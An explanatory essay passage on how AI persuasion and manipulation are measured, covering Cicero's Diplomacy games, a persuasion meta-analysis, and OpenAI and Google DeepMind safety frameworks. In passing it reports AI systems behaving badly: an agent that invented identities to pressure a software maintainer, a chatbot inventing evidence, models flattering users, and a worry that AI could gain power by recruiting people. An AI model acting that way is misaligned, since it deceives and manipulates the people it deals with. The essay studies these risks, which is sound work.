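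They then ran 24 games with human players, who recorded their planned moves before each round of negotiation. A player counted as persuaded if their final orders included a move that someone had suggested and that wasn't in their original plan. This measure uses the broad sense of persuasion, which covers any reason for changing a plan. Humans persuaded other humans in 21.1% of attempts, while Cicero persuaded humans in only 10.9%. Even so, Cicero won 20 of the 24 games.

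The number of wins overstates Cicero's advantage, because copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. But Cicero also ended with more territory than humans on average, whichever power it played. Since it won more while persuading less, Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute its success to its strategy.

Their games don't show exactly how persuasive Cicero was in 2022, because this time players knew a bot was in the game, and by the end they could usually identify it. They suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from humans, although Cicero broke its commitments less often than they did. People who distrust a machine may ignore its good suggestions. Both the praise and the correction concern a program from 2022, so they are little evidence of how well a current model negotiates.

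Their method is still useful. It amounts to running the same system with and without the means of influence:

*part due to communication = result with messages − result with the same strategy and no useful messages*

Official fraud figures lack the equivalent of the second term, which would be the losses without AI.

### Why studies disagree

A comparison that meets all eight criteria still holds only for the model, format and topic that the researchers tested. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies that compared language models with human persuaders, again in the broad sense. The studies had 17,422 participants and yielded 12 estimates. To put these on one scale, Hölbling and colleagues used a measure called Hedges' *g*, which is roughly:

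*g = (average result with AI − average result with humans) ÷ standard deviation*

The combined estimate was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. But the individual estimates varied a good deal, and about 76% of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The average can therefore be near zero even if AI is more persuasive in some settings and less persuasive in others.

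Hölbling and colleagues looked at three factors that might explain why studies' results differ: the model used, whether it sent a single message or held a conversation, and the topic. None made a clear difference by itself, but together they accounted for about 82% of the differences between studies.

That 82% is fragile, because 12 estimates are very few for three factors and the factors overlapped. All three estimates for Claude models came from conversations, and all five for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came from single messages. GPT-4 was tested in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health. So if AI did better in one study than another, it is hard to tell whether the reason was a newer model, the chance to reply or an easier topic. The studies also measured different outcomes, from quiz answers to people's ratings of how effective a message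 was.

The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result doesn't contradict the later experiments in which newer models beat champion debaters. Citing it to show that AI is no more persuasive than people would be overgeneralizing, as would citing the debates to show that AI is always more persuasive.

### What AI developers test

AI companies measure influence to help decide which models are safe to release. Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories in its Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and weapons such as biological and nuclear ones. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion and set five conditions for tracking a risk, which should be "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion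 through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal.

OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement which condition persuasion had failed to meet. The last condition is plausible, because changes in opinion tend to be gradual and often fade. But their consequences may last. A voter who changes her mind back a week after an election won't change the result, and a fraud victim who learns the truth the next morning may never recover the money.

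OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, which lists "harmful manipulation" among four systemic risks. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks, but it sets none for manipulation and calls its approach exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, particularly against influence operations.

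That argument is reasonable for reach, because a test before release can't show how many people a campaign will reach. But OpenAI can monitor only what happens on its own products, so it may see a scammer ask for a message without seeing whether the recipient believed it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The announcement concerns cybersecurity and control of the models and doesn't mention persuasion. OpenAI apparently hasn't published the new version yet.

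Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and severe harm could reasonably result. The harm must be additional to what would happen without generative AI, a comparison missing from the fraud figures. But Google gives no number for "substantially" and describes the level as exploratory.

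Google DeepMind (2026) links this threshold to the Gemini tests, which separately measured *efficacy*, how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour, and *propensity*, how often the model used any of eight manipulative tactics. On public policy, the version given manipulative instructions used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version, yet the researchers found no clear difference in how much the two influenced people. A developer who only counted manipulative tactics could therefore approve a very influential model or flag one that changes few minds.

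Efficacy has the opposite weakness. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that it includes changes produced by good arguments as well as manipulative ones, so a high score doesn't show that a model is manipulative. The test also involves much lower stakes than the severe harm the threshold concerns. For ethical reasons, the researchers used invented funds and supplements and very small sums, so someone still has to judge what the results imply about harm on that scale.

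### Rewriting a headline

People often summarize the experiments with debaters and canvassers as "AI is more persuasive than experts." Applying the eight criteria shows how much of that claim the evidence supports.

| Criterion | What the experiments allow one to claim |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Agreement with a policy stance, and gifts from a £1 bonus |
| Comparison | Champion debaters and professional canvassers, with an active control for attitudes |
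| Accuracy | Some of the AI's claims were false, and no version was limited to true ones |
| Disclosure | Nobody told participants whether their partner was an AI |
| Targets | People willing to discuss the issue, including many who opposed the stance |
| Selection and reach | Paid members of an online panel, which leaves open whether others would listen |
| Durability | Most of the effect on attitudes had gone after ten months |
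| Cause | Random assignment shows that the AI's conversations caused the larger change |

"Experts" is fair for the people tested, but "persuasive" is doubtful, because the experiments measured influence of any kind. The present tense and the lack of a setting also suggest a general ability. A more accurate version would be:

*In paid text conversations of about 14 minutes, leading AI models moved strangers' views on policy 4 to 6 points further on a 100-point scale than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. The models lost their lead over coached debaters when they had to write as briefly and slowly, and most of their effect faded within ten months.*

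That is too long for a headline. A shorter version, "AI beats expert debaters at changing minds in short text chats", leaves out how the effect fades and the false claims, but it keeps the outcome, the opponents and the setting. A reader who knows these is much less likely to conclude that AI could win an election.

Linch also treats the two settings separately, and rates AI lower outside the laboratory partly because people whose jobs depend on persuasion have adopted language models at about the normal rate for office work. Software engineers, whose work AI does well, adopted them much faster. This is suggestive, but firms may also hold back because their customers want to deal with a person or because the law limits what they can automate.

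### Whether the classification matters

Classifying influence is useful in practice mainly because different kinds need different defences. If Arup had required staff to ring head office before any large transfer, the fraud would probably have failed. That rule wouldn't help against a companion app that makes people feel guilty for leaving. Fact-checking wouldn't help either, because a message like "You're just going to leave?" contains no false claim, so the remedy is to stop the app from sending such messages. If an AI has changed someone's mind with sound and open arguments, the appropriate response is to offer a better argument or to do nothing.

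Persuasion and deception also differ in who is to blame. A fraud victim has a claim against the fraudster, but someone who hears an honest case for basic income and regrets agreeing with it is mostly responsible for that himself. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction by banning some manipulative techniques but not lawful persuasion.

Classification also identifies failed attempts. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish *process harm*, which manipulation causes by disrespecting a person's judgment, from *outcome harm*, which it causes only if it works and leaves the person worse off. The AI agent that invented identities to pressure a software maintainer changed nobody's mind. A measure of successful influence would score this attempt as zero, but the lies are worth knowing about because the next maintainer may believe them.

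Someone assessing the total risk from AI has good reason to count all forms of influence together. Linch worries that AI systems could take power partly by getting people to help them. In assessing that risk, it matters little whether a general joins a coup because of an argument, a lie or a threat to his reputation. Linch also includes habits that nobody planned as tactics, such as a model's tendency to flatter its users, which definitions based on intention can easily miss.

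Separate limits for each class could also give false comfort. Suppose a company won't release an AI agent if any one kind of influence gets passwords from more than 5% of its staff. In tests, honest-sounding requests work on 4%, lies on 4% and pressure on 4%, so the agent passes. But a real attacker could try all three on the same person. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

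*1 − 0.96³ ≈ 11.5%*

The true figure would probably be lower, because people who see through a lie may also be harder to pressure. In the extreme case where the same 4% fall for every method, the figure would stay at 4%. The company can find the true figure only by testing the methods together.

Blocking one method of persuasion may also lead an AI to rely on others. When the conspiracy chatbot could no longer invent evidence, it apparently used suggestive facts instead, and it kept much of its persuasive effect where it still argued for the theory. Estimating the benefit of a ban on lying from the share of false claims could easily have given the wrong answer.

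However, points on an attitude scale, clicks on a link, pounds given to charity and seconds spent in an app can't be meaningfully added into a single total. The total would also include influence that benefits people. A chatbot that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory shows much the same ability as one that talks someone into it, so counting both makes sense when estimating what a model can do, but not when estimating how much harm it has done.

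To judge how worried to be about a model's capabilities, testers should let it combine every method and report how often people take the target action. To decide what to do about the result, they also need to know which methods worked, so they should repeat the test with lies, pressure and concealment removed one at a time.
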